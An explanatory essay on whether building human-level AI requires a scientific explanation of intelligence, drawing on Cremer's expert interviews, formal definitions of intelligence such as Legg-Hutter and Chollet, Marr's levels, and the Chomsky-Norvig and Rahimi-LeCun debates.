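# Whether Human-Level AI Needs a Scientific Explanation of Intelligence: The Dispute over Theory in Deep Learning

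## The dispute and the interview study that mapped it

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether people can build human-level AI without a scientific explanation of intelligence. Most recent progress in the field has come from deep learning, in which engineers train an artificial neural network on examples instead of writing out the rules it should follow. Some experts expect deep learning to reach human-level AI through bigger networks, more data, and trial and error, even if nobody ever explains intelligence. Others think researchers must first explain at least a good part of it, because otherwise they cannot tell which of their successes lead towards human-level AI.

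In 1955 John McCarthy and the other founders of AI hoped to describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. With deep learning, researchers build the machine without first having such a description, and they may or may not find one later.

If current methods face few fundamental limits, human-level AI could come sooner and leave less time to prepare for it. The question also matters to laboratories deciding where to put their people and money. Around 2020, OpenAI concentrated on scaling up existing methods, while DeepMind paid more attention to lessons from biological brains and from older "symbolic" approaches, which use explicit rules.

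### Neural networks and how people train them

A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into output numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Layers of simple units carry out the calculation. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function (a common one turns negative sums into zero). The *architecture* specifies how many layers there are, how many units each layer has, and which units feed which. People choose the architecture, and a training program adjusts the weights, which usually start out as random numbers.

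The program feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the right answer and computes an error, or *loss*. It then works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little way in the direction that lowers it. Researchers call this gradient descent. For a weight *w*, a loss *L* and a small step size *η*, the rule is:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

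A toy network with a single weight, *w*, multiplies its input by *w*. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 6, and *w* starts at 1. The output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The derivative of the squared error, (2*w* − 6)², is 4(2*w* − 6), or −16, so with a step size of 0.05 the weight rises from 1 to 1.8. The output is then 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. After enough repetitions, *w* settles near 3 and the network triples its input, although no programmer wrote that rule. The rule is easy to read from a single weight, but working out what a large network with billions of weights has learned is a research problem.

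Deep learning applies this procedure end to end in networks with many layers, using the error at the output to adjust every weight, all the way back to the raw input. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) recount in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* that language programs before 2018 ran text through a chain of separate modules, many of them coded by hand, that split sentences, tagged parts of speech and parsed grammar. A single network trained end to end did better, given enough data and weights, but engineers lost the intermediate steps they had been able to inspect.

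Researchers count training arithmetic in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in a computer's decimal-like format. Leech and colleagues measure large training runs in petaflop-days, each of which is a day's work for a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They put the growth in training computation between 2010 and 2020 at ten orders of magnitude, a factor of ten billion.

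People write down surprisingly little of this themselves. Leech and colleagues cite a calculation by Arora and Zhang, who took the best practices of 2011 as given and specified a complete recipe for a network with 95% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, in 1,032 bits. That is 129 bytes, about the length of a sentence. Such a recipe produces millions of weights, which are hard to interpret because the network spreads each piece of information over many units and because training selects the weights for low error, regardless of whether a person could understand them. Oregon State University's 2026 course notes, *Exploration 5.1*, draw the usual contrast between the training methods, which are well understood, and the internal process behind a particular prediction, which is hard to dissect. Engineers do know every step of the training procedure, but that doesn't mean they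 know why those steps produce a network that works on cases it has never seen.

### Twenty-five interviews

By the late 2010s, several surveys had asked experts when human-level AI would arrive. In one of them, the aggregate forecast of 352 machine learning researchers was a 50% chance within 45 years of 2016. Individual answers ranged from high confidence that it would arrive within a decade to a 10% chance by the end of the century. Such surveys recorded that experts disagreed but not why. In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone criticized them for also leaving out what kinds of progress would change an expert's mind.

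In *Deep limitations?* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer tried to collect the reasons. Cremer, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 about the limitations of deep learning as a route to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). She defined HLMI as a "general or specific algorithmic system that collectively performs like average adults" on tests of the cognitive abilities that economically relevant tasks require. Her definition ignores cost, whereas the 2016 survey required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The word "collectively" also allows a set of narrow programs to qualify if together they cover all the abilities tested.

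Her definition concerns only performance. A system could meet it without anyone understanding how it worked, so the definition leaves the dispute about theory open. Cremer admitted that no such battery of cognitive tests for algorithms existed. She called HLMI an ill-defined fiction at that stage, but thought its vagueness left each expert free to choose which skills to judge deep learning by. Two experts who disagreed may therefore have had different skills in mind.

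Cremer chose her interviewees for relevance and spread (purposive and stratified sampling). Eight worked in machine learning and seven in other parts of computer science. The rest were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. She included other fields because experts on machine learning, who are easy to find at the field's conferences, may not be experts on intelligence. Seniority ranged from doctoral students to professors. Most of the interviewees lived around London, Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area.

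Cremer conducted semi-structured interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, using a guide of core questions but letting people answer freely. She asked what deep learning would never be able to do, whether image recognition shows that networks understand concepts, and why no one could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper. She adapted the questions to each person, so philosophers, for example, did not have to discuss adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool a network).

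She compiled 40 limitations from the answers, keeping the experts' own vocabulary and not ranking them. Cremer and Whittlestone also drew on 25 interviews with the same opening questions, and turned such limitations into a list of capabilities that AI had yet to reach. The list includes causal reasoning, common sense, grammar, object permanence (treating a thing as still there when it is out of sight), mathematical reasoning, learning from small amounts of data, and the ability to propose theories and testable hypotheses.

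Cremer then looked for what she called the origins of disagreement. She used inductive content analysis, in which the researcher sorts interview material into themes drawn from the material itself. She counted a theme as an origin only if optimists and pessimists both appealed to it and drew opposite conclusions. Optimists here are people who gave deep learning a higher chance of leading to HLMI, and pessimists are people who gave it a lower one, regardless of whether they thought HLMI would be good.

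Generalisation shows how the test works. Optimists in the study were impressed by how well trained networks handle test examples that they did not see in training. Pessimists can point to how the same networks handle situations that differ from the training data. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), a critical essay from the same year, describes systems that make unpredictable errors in such situations because they have learned statistical associations that give right answers for the wrong reasons. Both observations are accurate, but people who accept both can still disagree about which one to extrapolate.

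Five topics passed:

- abstraction, or whether current networks form abstract representations effectively
- generalisation, or whether the networks' ability to generalise is a reason for optimism
- explanatory, causal models, or whether networks need to build such models of their environment and can do so
- emergence of planning, or whether a complex enough environment would lead deep learning systems to develop long-range reasoning and planning
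- intervention, or whether deep learning can support, and will require, learning by acting in a complex real environment

Leech and colleagues later repeated the five origins and added sample efficiency, the question of whether deep learning can learn from a few examples as people do. Learning from little data was already on Cremer and Whittlestone's list of missing capabilities. The list of origins is therefore a list of contested evidence, and it could omit a serious obstacle that only one camp raised.

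### What the experts believed about theory

Cremer reported the need for a scientific understanding of intelligence under "common beliefs", the background convictions that tended to go with each camp, rather than as one of the five origins. Read literally, her rule might have allowed it as an origin, since both camps noticed how little theory there was and drew opposite conclusions. She probably left it out because she reserved the term for open scientific questions about networks and intelligence, and this is a belief about how research succeeds.

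Optimists believed that trial and error could bring rapid progress towards HLMI even if the theoretical understanding of deep learning improved little. They found it plausible that researchers already had all the foundational insights and had stumbled on the core components of intelligence through deep learning. New abilities such as reasoning and planning might then appear as networks grew. One optimist thought that existing techniques "would certainly work given evolutionary amounts of compute", presumably meaning computation on the scale of biological evolution. Another expected incremental steps to be enough, such as training networks on code from GitHub.

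Pessimists thought that essential insights were missing and that research methods themselves might have to change. They noted the lack of a scientific understanding of deep learning and doubted that trial and error could guide researchers towards a goal as ill-defined as HLMI. One remarked drily that people who believe they can build a solution without knowing the problem probably also believe they can do AI. Another called the expectation of continued success "blind faith unsupported by facts". They also complained that habits such as using poor benchmarks and leaving negative results unpublished make trial and error less informative than it could be.

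The pessimists make two separable claims. One is that insights are missing, meaning that today's networks lack some ingredient. The other is that trial and error is a poor way for researchers to find it. A researcher could accept the first claim and still expect tinkerers to find the ingredient through luck and persistence, with the explanation arriving years later or never.

The argument about steering is that trial and error works only with a signal that shows whether the latest variant is better than the last. For HLMI that signal is poor because nobody has agreed on what to measure, so researchers will improve whatever they can measure and may drift away from what they want. Cremer's remark that suitable tests did not exist lends some support to the claim that the signal is poor. But the argument strictly supports only the need for a better measure. To conclude that researchers need a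 theory of intelligence, one must also assume that nobody can design a good measure without such a theory. An optimist can deny that assumption and add that a broad collection of imperfect tests may be enough to guide progress.

The two camps could also interpret the same gap differently. When a network handled grammar badly, pessimists took this as a sign of a missing insight. Optimists either expected deep learning to master grammar eventually or doubted that the skill was essential to intelligence. The evidence available in 2019 wasn't enough to show which interpretation was right.

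The experts were less polarised than the quotations suggest. All 25 considered deep learning useful, and they seldom took a definite stance, differing mostly in how likely they thought each possibility was. People at both ends of the spectrum believed that their own view took better account of the uncertainty. One optimist argued that anyone who puts the chance of success within ten years at 0.1% must be more than 99% sure that many reasonable models of progress are wrong, which is an odd level of confidence in a field with so little theory.

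The dispute was also taking place in public. On 26 March 2020, as the interviews were ending, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Danny Lange, who led AI work at the software company Unity, took part in the event covered in MIT Technology Review's *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology's future* (2020). *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* comes close to the pessimists' view of theory, but it attributes bad *predictions* of when human-level AI will arrive to our poor understanding of intelligence. That could be true even if building human-level AI doesn't require understanding intelligence. People who do not know what intelligence consists of will forecast badly, and may be as surprised by an early success as by a long delay.

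### Two meanings of "explanatory model"

In the list of origins, "explanatory, causal models" means models that a *machine* builds of its surroundings. Cremer asked whether it is "necessary, possible and feasible" for deep learning to construct them, and took the idea from *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* by Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016). They argued that a machine with truly human-like thinking must go beyond recognising patterns and build causal models that support explanation and understanding. They also wanted such machines to ground their learning in intuitive theories of physics and psychology, and to combine old knowledge to pick up new tasks quickly. A forum post, *what achievements have people claimed will be warning signs*, uses the phrase in the same sense. It starts from the complaint that current methods can't build good causal models, and treats a machine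 that does build them as a warning that human-level AI is near.

Whether researchers need an explanation of intelligence is a different question from whether an AI system needs an explanatory model of the world. Engineers completely understand the thermostat, which has no explanatory model of anything. Conversely, a cyclist can explain why her bicycle stays up, although no scientist can yet fully explain how her brain produces that explanation. Similarly, a network might acquire a rich causal model of the world through training without its makers understanding intelligence any better than before.

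Cremer and Whittlestone's list of milestones on the way to HLMI shows how easily a machine's skills can be confused with advances in science. "Theorising and hypothesising" is something the machine would do. "Interpretability" is the ability of *humans* to interpret what goes on inside a network so that they can manipulate it, which makes it as much a scientific achievement as a skill of the system.

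If machines need causal models, if training alone will not produce them, and if engineers can only build in what they understand, then researchers must understand how such models work. Lake and colleagues lean toward this argument when they turn to cognitive science for the ingredients of intelligence and propose combining neural networks with more structured models. All three premises are open to dispute, and the second divided Cremer's readers as it had divided her interviewees. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader argued that deep learning alone could not produce causal models because networks only fit curves to data. Another was fairly confident that causal models would not be a major problem.

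### Limits of the study and the objection from GPT-3

Cremer selected people for the variety of their arguments, so the study does not show how common each view was, in the sample or in the field. She kept the speakers anonymous, and she neither judged their arguments nor added literature for or against them. One person did all the interviewing, note-taking and coding, so no second coder checked whether the same five topics would emerge. She described the list of origins as subjective by nature. She also reported a bias in the sample towards white, male researchers, which by her count covered 23 of the 25 participants; several women had declined to take part.

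The experts also used key words such as "abstraction" and "generalisation" differently, so some of their disagreement may be verbal. They did not agree on what deep learning is, either. Cremer took it to mean the end-to-end training of many-layered networks through differentiable steps, which gradients can pass through. This definition is so broad that if a researcher discovered a new principle and implemented it in such a network, an optimist could count it as a success for deep learning, while a pessimist could say the missing insight had been found. Cremer expected the definition to keep changing, and warned against using her data to estimate progress more than a few years ahead.

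Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had argued for the power of scaling, thought the interview data was already out of date. He pointed out in the online discussion that the interviews came before GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, and before several other results in image generation and planning. He found some of the quotations "endearingly obsolete". He teased the optimist who had mentioned GitHub for an outdated choice of architecture, but granted that the idea of training on code had worked out well. He was harsher on the pessimists, whose attitude he described as "pessimism masquerading as intellectual seriousness", and he guessed that they would now say the same things more loudly.

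Cremer replied that she had written the paper so that readers could engage with the position opposite to their own. She said that no position had rested on papers alone, so a year of new results would not make the analysis irrelevant or clearly favor one side. Worldviews that nobody could yet falsify influenced both camps. She added that her interviewees had been neither loud nor angry.

Branwen was right about the dates, and the list of limitations has held up poorly. Another reader, who came back to it in 2023, judged that most of the supposed barriers had been overcome, and gave grammar as an example. Networks learned to write grammatical sentences without anyone first supplying an agreed scientific account of grammar, roughly as the optimists had predicted. But grammar is one skill, and the pessimists' doubt concerned the whole set of skills and the lack of a definition for it.

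Cremer's defence is harder to assess, because it protects the analysis but weakens the positions the analysis describes. If no present evidence can test part of a worldview, its holder has no reason to reconsider that part when a network does something new. Branwen's suspicion about the pessimists then starts to look fair, though it would apply equally to optimists who blame every failure on a shortage of computing power. As a remedy, Cremer had suggested in the paper that pessimists name in advance the tasks that would make them more optimistic if solved, and that optimists try to solve those tasks with deep learning.

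## What would count as an explanation of intelligence

Cremer's remedy would show both camps when a machine had done something new, but not whether anyone had explained intelligence. People use "understanding intelligence" for four different achievements:

- a definition of what intelligence is
- an account of how brains or minds produce it
- a theory of deep learning, which would explain why training yields networks that work and how they will behave
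- an account of how one particular trained network works

A person can have any one of these without the others, as a very small network shows. It takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, multiplies each by its own weight and outputs the total, *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*. An engineer trains it by gradient descent on pairs of numbers and their sums until both weights settle near 1, so that the network adds its two inputs.

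A person can have one kind of explanation of addition without having the others. A logician can define addition exactly without knowing how any person or machine carries it out. A psychologist can describe how a six-year-old adds 3 to 8 by counting on from 8 without being able to define addition for fractions. A mathematician can prove that gradient descent with small enough steps finds the best weights for a network of this shape without knowing that the engineer trained it on sums. Anyone who reads the finished network's two weights and sees that both are 1 can tell that it adds, even without having heard of gradient descent.

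The engineer herself needs none of the four. She could get her examples just by copying the numbers from a box of old till receipts with two items on each. For intelligence, the closest equivalent to the receipts is the record of what people have written and done, and it is much less obvious that copying from that record is enough.

Large neural networks are hard to understand even though nothing in them is hidden. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson points out that researchers can inspect every parameter of a network and know exactly which mathematical function it computes. If they still feel that they don't understand it, they must want something more than the function. Thompson also mentions a definition of understanding as "being able to build". Pessimists clearly mean something stronger, because under that definition whoever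 built human-level AI would automatically understand it, and there would be no dispute about theory.

### A definition in one formula

The most ambitious definition of intelligence is mathematical. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned each part of the sentence into mathematics:

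*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*

The agent, *π*, is anything that chooses actions. Formally, it is a rule that uses the whole history of observations, rewards and actions to assign a probability to each possible next action. An environment, *μ*, is a rule that uses the history to assign a probability to each possible next observation and reward. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the goal. For example, one environment might be a game of chess that gives a reward for winning. The set *E* contains every such environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in *μ*.

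*K*(*μ*), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on some agreed computer, the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a random string of that length almost certainly has no short program. The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program. *Υ* (capital upsilon) is the agent's final score.

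The environments in *E* need unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits, as part of intelligence. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter found a polynomial that fits just as well and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

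A toy example with three environments and invented complexities shows how the sum works. Each environment lasts 100 rounds and gives a reward of 0.01 for each success. The first rewards pressing the left of two buttons, the second rewards pressing whichever button the agent did not press last time, and the third presents a chess problem in every round. One agent is a simple learner that presses at random until it finds the pattern, which takes 10 rounds in the left-button environment and 20 in the alternating one. Half of its random presses succeed by luck. It cannot solve the chess problems. The other agent is a chess computer that solves every problem but cannot press buttons.

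| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess computer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button | 2 | 1/4 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Alternating buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Chess problems | 8 | 1/256 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.95/4 + 0.90/8 = 0.35. The chess computer scores only 1/256, or about 0.004, despite being perfect at the hardest task. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, below an agent that only keeps a table of which actions have worked. The real gap would be much wider, because a description of chess needs far more than 8 bits. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticizes the measure because environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less decide almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

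### The perfect agent and why no computer can run it

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. At every step, AIXI gives each environment that could have produced its history a probability based on how simple the environment is and how well it predicted that history. It then calculates how much reward each possible course of action would earn in each environment and takes the action with the highest expected total.

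No program can do this exactly, because no program can compute *K*. To be sure of having the shortest program for something, a computer would have to check what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run for a very long time before stopping, while others never stop, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can tell the two apart. So a search may find a short program but can't, in general, prove that no shorter one exists. Legg and Hutter add that even if *K* were known, calculating the expected rewards accurately would be infeasible in practice.

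*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the action that the standard form of AIXI would take, even if it need not signal when it has settled. Such a program does exist for an agent that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward.

Another problem is that scores depend on the choice of reference machine. Someone could pick a machine whose built-in commands describe chess in 1 bit and the two button games in 4 and 5 bits. The chess computer would then score 0.5 and the learner about 0.09, although neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could shift in this way and expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

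Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later showed how much the measure depends on the choice of weights. They start from any computable behaviour, such as pressing the left button forever, and choose weights that make AIXI assign a high probability to a world that behaves normally until the agent does anything else, and then gives no reward ever again. AIXI keeps pressing left as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so, so it never collects evidence against this belief. With suitable weights, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum and any computable behaviour can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" unless someone finds a natural reference machine, and nobody had found one.

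### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet starts from a different intuition. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is only the product of intelligence, and that developers can buy as much skill as they like at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. Intelligence, for him, is the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. Each task contributes roughly this much to the score:

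skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the useful information about the task that the system starts with, and *experience* is the new, relevant information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the shortest program that was perfect in training also handles the new situations, and it rises with the amount of extra information needed to adapt that program. Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. The one that used 0.5 units of priors and experience combined scores 0.8, and the one that used 2 units scores 0.2. The full formula also weights each task by how much people value it, and averages over tasks and over the ways training might go.

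Chollet trusts simplicity less than Legg and Hutter do. In his example, a program learns from two points on a line, one at −0.75 labeled "false" and one at 0.15 labeled "true". The shortest rule is to answer "true" above zero, but it fails on a later point at −0.1 whose label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. AIXI also keeps every hypothesis that fits its history and only gives the simpler ones more weight, so the conflict is smaller than the example suggests.

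Legg and Hutter's deeper disagreement with Chollet is about scope. They want a single scale for all possible agents, and they admit that humans might not score especially well on it. Chollet considers "universal intelligence" an unsound goal and would measure machines against people on tasks that matter to people. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a crude rule of always going to the farthest point next.

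HLMI, as Cremer defined it, has roughly the same human scope as Chollet's definition of intelligence, but it measures skill rather than efficient learning. A machine could therefore qualify as HLMI and still score poorly on Chollet's measure because its makers had used enormous amounts of data. Two experts might agree about everything the machine did and disagree about whether it was intelligent. Chollet offers his definition as a useful one rather than the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) similarly doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it.

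### What a builder gets from a definition

Even a perfect definition of intelligence may not help much in designing a machine. The rules of chess define checkmate completely, yet a person can know them by heart and have no idea how to program a good player. Legg and Hutter's formula deliberately places no limits on how the agent works inside. They discuss the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which passes for intelligent by looking up every answer in a gigantic table, and reply that they "simply do not care" how an agent gets its results. A definition that treats the table and a clever algorithm alike can't help a designer get from the first to the second. The closest the theory comes to a blueprint is AIXI, which no computer can run.

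A definition can, however, provide a target. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, warned that without a more precise definition, researchers would lack reliable ways to measure progress towards general intelligence. Chollet goes further and suggests treating the creation of an intelligent system as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is to maximise a computable approximation of his formula. This makes a definition more valuable to people who work by trial and error than to those who design from first principles, because people with a good score to maximise can select the best variant without explaining why it scored highest.

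A practical test can only approximate the ideal definition of intelligence, so a system might pass the test without meeting the definition. Legg and Hutter compare this to defining a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of tests, which would let anyone construct a regular sequence that passed them all. They therefore prefer to keep the ideal definition and go on improving the tests. The same worry applies to Chollet's approach. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which presents the latest test based on his definition, reduces efficiency to the number of actions a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests in this family may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. A correct definition would not remove that risk, because engineers can only optimise something they can compute.

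### Marr's levels and the feathers

In *Vision* (1982), David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation of how a system works. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and which steps lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register. It computes addition, which is appropriate because the bill should not depend on the order in which the customer unpacks the basket. Its algorithm might be to add decimal digits from right to left and carry, and its parts might be cogs or transistors.

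Marr thought that scientists too often tried to understand perception from neurons alone, which he compared to trying to understand bird flight from feathers alone. The shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. By the same reasoning, neither a complete wiring diagram of a brain nor a printout of a network's billions of weights would explain intelligence unless researchers also knew what the system was computing and why.

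This is a strong argument that understanding flight requires knowing aerodynamics. But birds evolved without anyone knowing aerodynamics, so the argument does not show that producing flight requires such knowledge. Marr's levels also describe a finished system, so they have no obvious place for a theory of deep learning, which concerns how training produces that system.

### Chomsky, Norvig and the bees

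According to the introduction to an interview with the linguist Noam Chomsky on chomsky.info (2012), neuroscientists who study animal behaviour routinely neglect Marr's levels. Chomsky had made a similar complaint about AI the year before, at a symposium for the 150th anniversary of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the transcript on the linguistics blog Language Log, he said that computational cognitive science had developed a notion of success that was new in the history of science, "approximating unanalyzed data". MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) reports that he compared this to researchers statistically simulating the dance of a bee returning to the hive without trying to understand why the bee dances.

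Chomsky's case is strongest when the simulation works perfectly. Suppose someone films thousands of bee dances and fits a model that predicts the next movement better than any biologist could. They might still not know that the dance directs other bees to food, which is the most interesting thing about it. Biologists learned this by moving the food and watching where the bees went. Such experiments can distinguish a cause from a coincidence, whereas a model fitted to recordings of ordinary dances may reproduce both equally well.

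Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He grants that engineering success is neither the goal nor the measure of science, but observes that science and engineering develop together, and that a working model is evidence, though not proof, that something in it is scientifically right. He thinks science needs both facts and theories, and that Chomsky leans too far towards theories. The Kurzweil Library's *Norvig vs. Chomsky and the fight for the future of AI* (2011) describes Norvig's basic position as the belief that a simple model may not be able to describe what goes on inside nature's black box. If language is that complicated, a linguist who insists on a compact theory will either never find one or settle for one that is elegant but false.

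Thompson similarly argues, using another author's image, that a fixed preference for simple theories is no better a guide to a complex truth than a thermometer stuck at zero is to the temperature. Newton's work also gives Norvig some support. His law of gravitation predicted the motions of the planets very accurately, and although he declined to guess what caused gravity, few people would deny that the law was a scientific achievement.

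I think a good prediction can leave the interesting question unanswered, as Chomsky argues, and still count as evidence, as Norvig argues.

 

Twelve years later Chomsky made a different claim, about what the machines can achieve. Fortune (2023) quotes him as writing that programs such as ChatGPT differ profoundly from humans in how they reason and use language, and that these differences "place significant limitations on what these programs can do". This does not follow from his 2011 complaint that such models do not explain language, because a model could write excellent prose even if linguists learned nothing from it.

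Neuroscientists are having a similar argument about vision. Some neural networks predict much better than traditional models how cells in the visual system will respond to new images. Critics reply, as Thompson reports, that this replaces one black box with another. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system*, think the question is badly posed. A network might capture the order in which the brain processes an image but misrepresent what happens at each stage, and so explain only part of how vision works. They add that two scientists who disagree about whether a network explains vision can both be right if they are asking different questions.

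### Five senses of "needed"

The word "needed" causes as much confusion as the word "explanation". An explanation of intelligence might be:

- logically required, so that no amount of luck or computing power could replace it
- required at an affordable cost, because building without it would take more computing power, data or time than anyone has
- helpful for speed, so that people would succeed without it but later
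- required to recognise success, because otherwise nobody could tell human-level AI from a good imitation, or progress from drift
- required for trust, because people could not otherwise rely on the machine in situations where they have not tested it

The claim of logical necessity is the easiest to reject, because evolution produced human intelligence without a definition or theory of it. Unless brains have some property that no machine could reproduce, a blind process could in principle produce human-level AI too. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years and a planet full of animals, so its success is little evidence that a laboratory could do the same at an affordable cost. The claim about speed is so weak that an optimist can accept it without conceding anything. The main dispute about *building* human-level AI is therefore whether it can be done at an affordable cost without a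 theory.

Recognition and trust require different explanations. To recognise success, researchers need a definition of intelligence, or at least tests that stand in for one. An account of the brain would help only indirectly. Trust depends more on knowing how a particular network works, or on a theory that predicts how trained networks behave. An engineer who had tested the adding network on ten thousand sums would still be guessing about the next one, whereas someone who had read its two weights could vouch for its answers to sums that nobody had tried. A high average score, on Legg and Hutter's measure or any other, gives no such assurance about an individual case.

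Two of Cremer's interviewees seem to contradict each other but could both be right, because they had different senses of needing an explanation in mind. The optimist who said that existing techniques would work "given evolutionary amounts of compute" was denying that an explanation is logically required. The pessimist who mocked people for trying to build a solution without knowing the problem was asking for a definition, so that researchers could tell whether they were getting closer. To find a real disagreement, they would have to discuss how much computing power the search would take without better guidance, and whether a collection of imperfect tests could provide that guidance.

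## The argument from the history of technology

Engineers have often built useful machines before anyone could explain why they worked, and optimists about deep learning see no reason human-level AI should be an exception. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, gave a well-known list of examples in December 2017, during a dispute over whether machine learning had become alchemy.

### The alchemy quarrel

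The quarrel began at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won a "test of time" prize for an older paper. Rahimi said in the acceptance talk that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he credited alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and medicines, and machine learning with programs that play Go and recognise voices. But the alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi was uneasy because people were starting to use machine learning in health care and public debate, where he wanted systems built on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

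Rahimi and Recht (2017) revisited some of the talk's examples in *An Addendum to Alchemy*. In two of them, changing the order in which a computer added up numbers led gradient descent to a very different solution. The order matters because computers round. On a machine that keeps three digits, 1,001 becomes 1,000, so 1,000 + 1 − 1,000 gives 0, while 1,000 − 1,000 + 1 gives 1. Another example was weaker than they had thought. A colleague traced it to an ordinary software bug, in which a program rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1 and then divided by zero.

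They also complained, more generally, that it is hard to improve a system by thinking about one part at a time. Researchers adjust a network's architecture until gradient descent can train it, so the architecture and the training method come to depend on each other. If someone then switches to a method that reduces the training error faster, the resulting network may do worse on new examples.

LeCun replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that the invention has "almost always" come before the theory, and listed the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory and the computer before computer science. He likened criticising engineers because theory hadn't caught up to criticising James Watt for not being Sadi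 Carnot, the founder of thermodynamics. He also called such criticism dangerous, because the same attitude had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years. He compared people who use only methods they can prove things about to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light, knowing the keys are elsewhere.

In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with LeCun about practical work. But he thought that people who want to understand the terrain can sensibly start under the street light, where they can see, and extend the light from there.

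Rahimi replied within hours in *Response to Yann LeCun*. He thought the problem was teaching rather than a lack of theory, and said that "math for math's sake won't help". In his view, experts like LeCun had built up good intuitions by running many experiments, but they talked about entire models at once, and newcomers could not learn from that. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would pass the intuitions on. He also agreed that alchemical methods were important, since they solve immediate problems quickly.

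In the addendum, Rahimi and Recht also explained that by rigour they meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They objected to trying things until a benchmark score went up, and wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run. A press report that Bownds (2018) excerpted on his blog includes some concrete proposals. One is the *ablation study*, in which researchers delete parts of an algorithm one at a time to find out what each contributes. Another is to break down a system's average score to check whether an improvement in one area has made another worse. In the same report, François Chollet complained that people chose learning rates (the step size *η* in gradient descent) by "folklore and magic spells".

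LeCun agreed that simple theorems would be good but doubted that they existed for neural networks. According to Synced, he compared the situation to the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under each other's gravity, for which nobody has a general formula. The comparison slightly supports his opponents' case, because astronomers can still use Newton's laws to calculate the orbits step by step as accurately as they need. A theory of deep learning might similarly be useful without yielding neat theorems.

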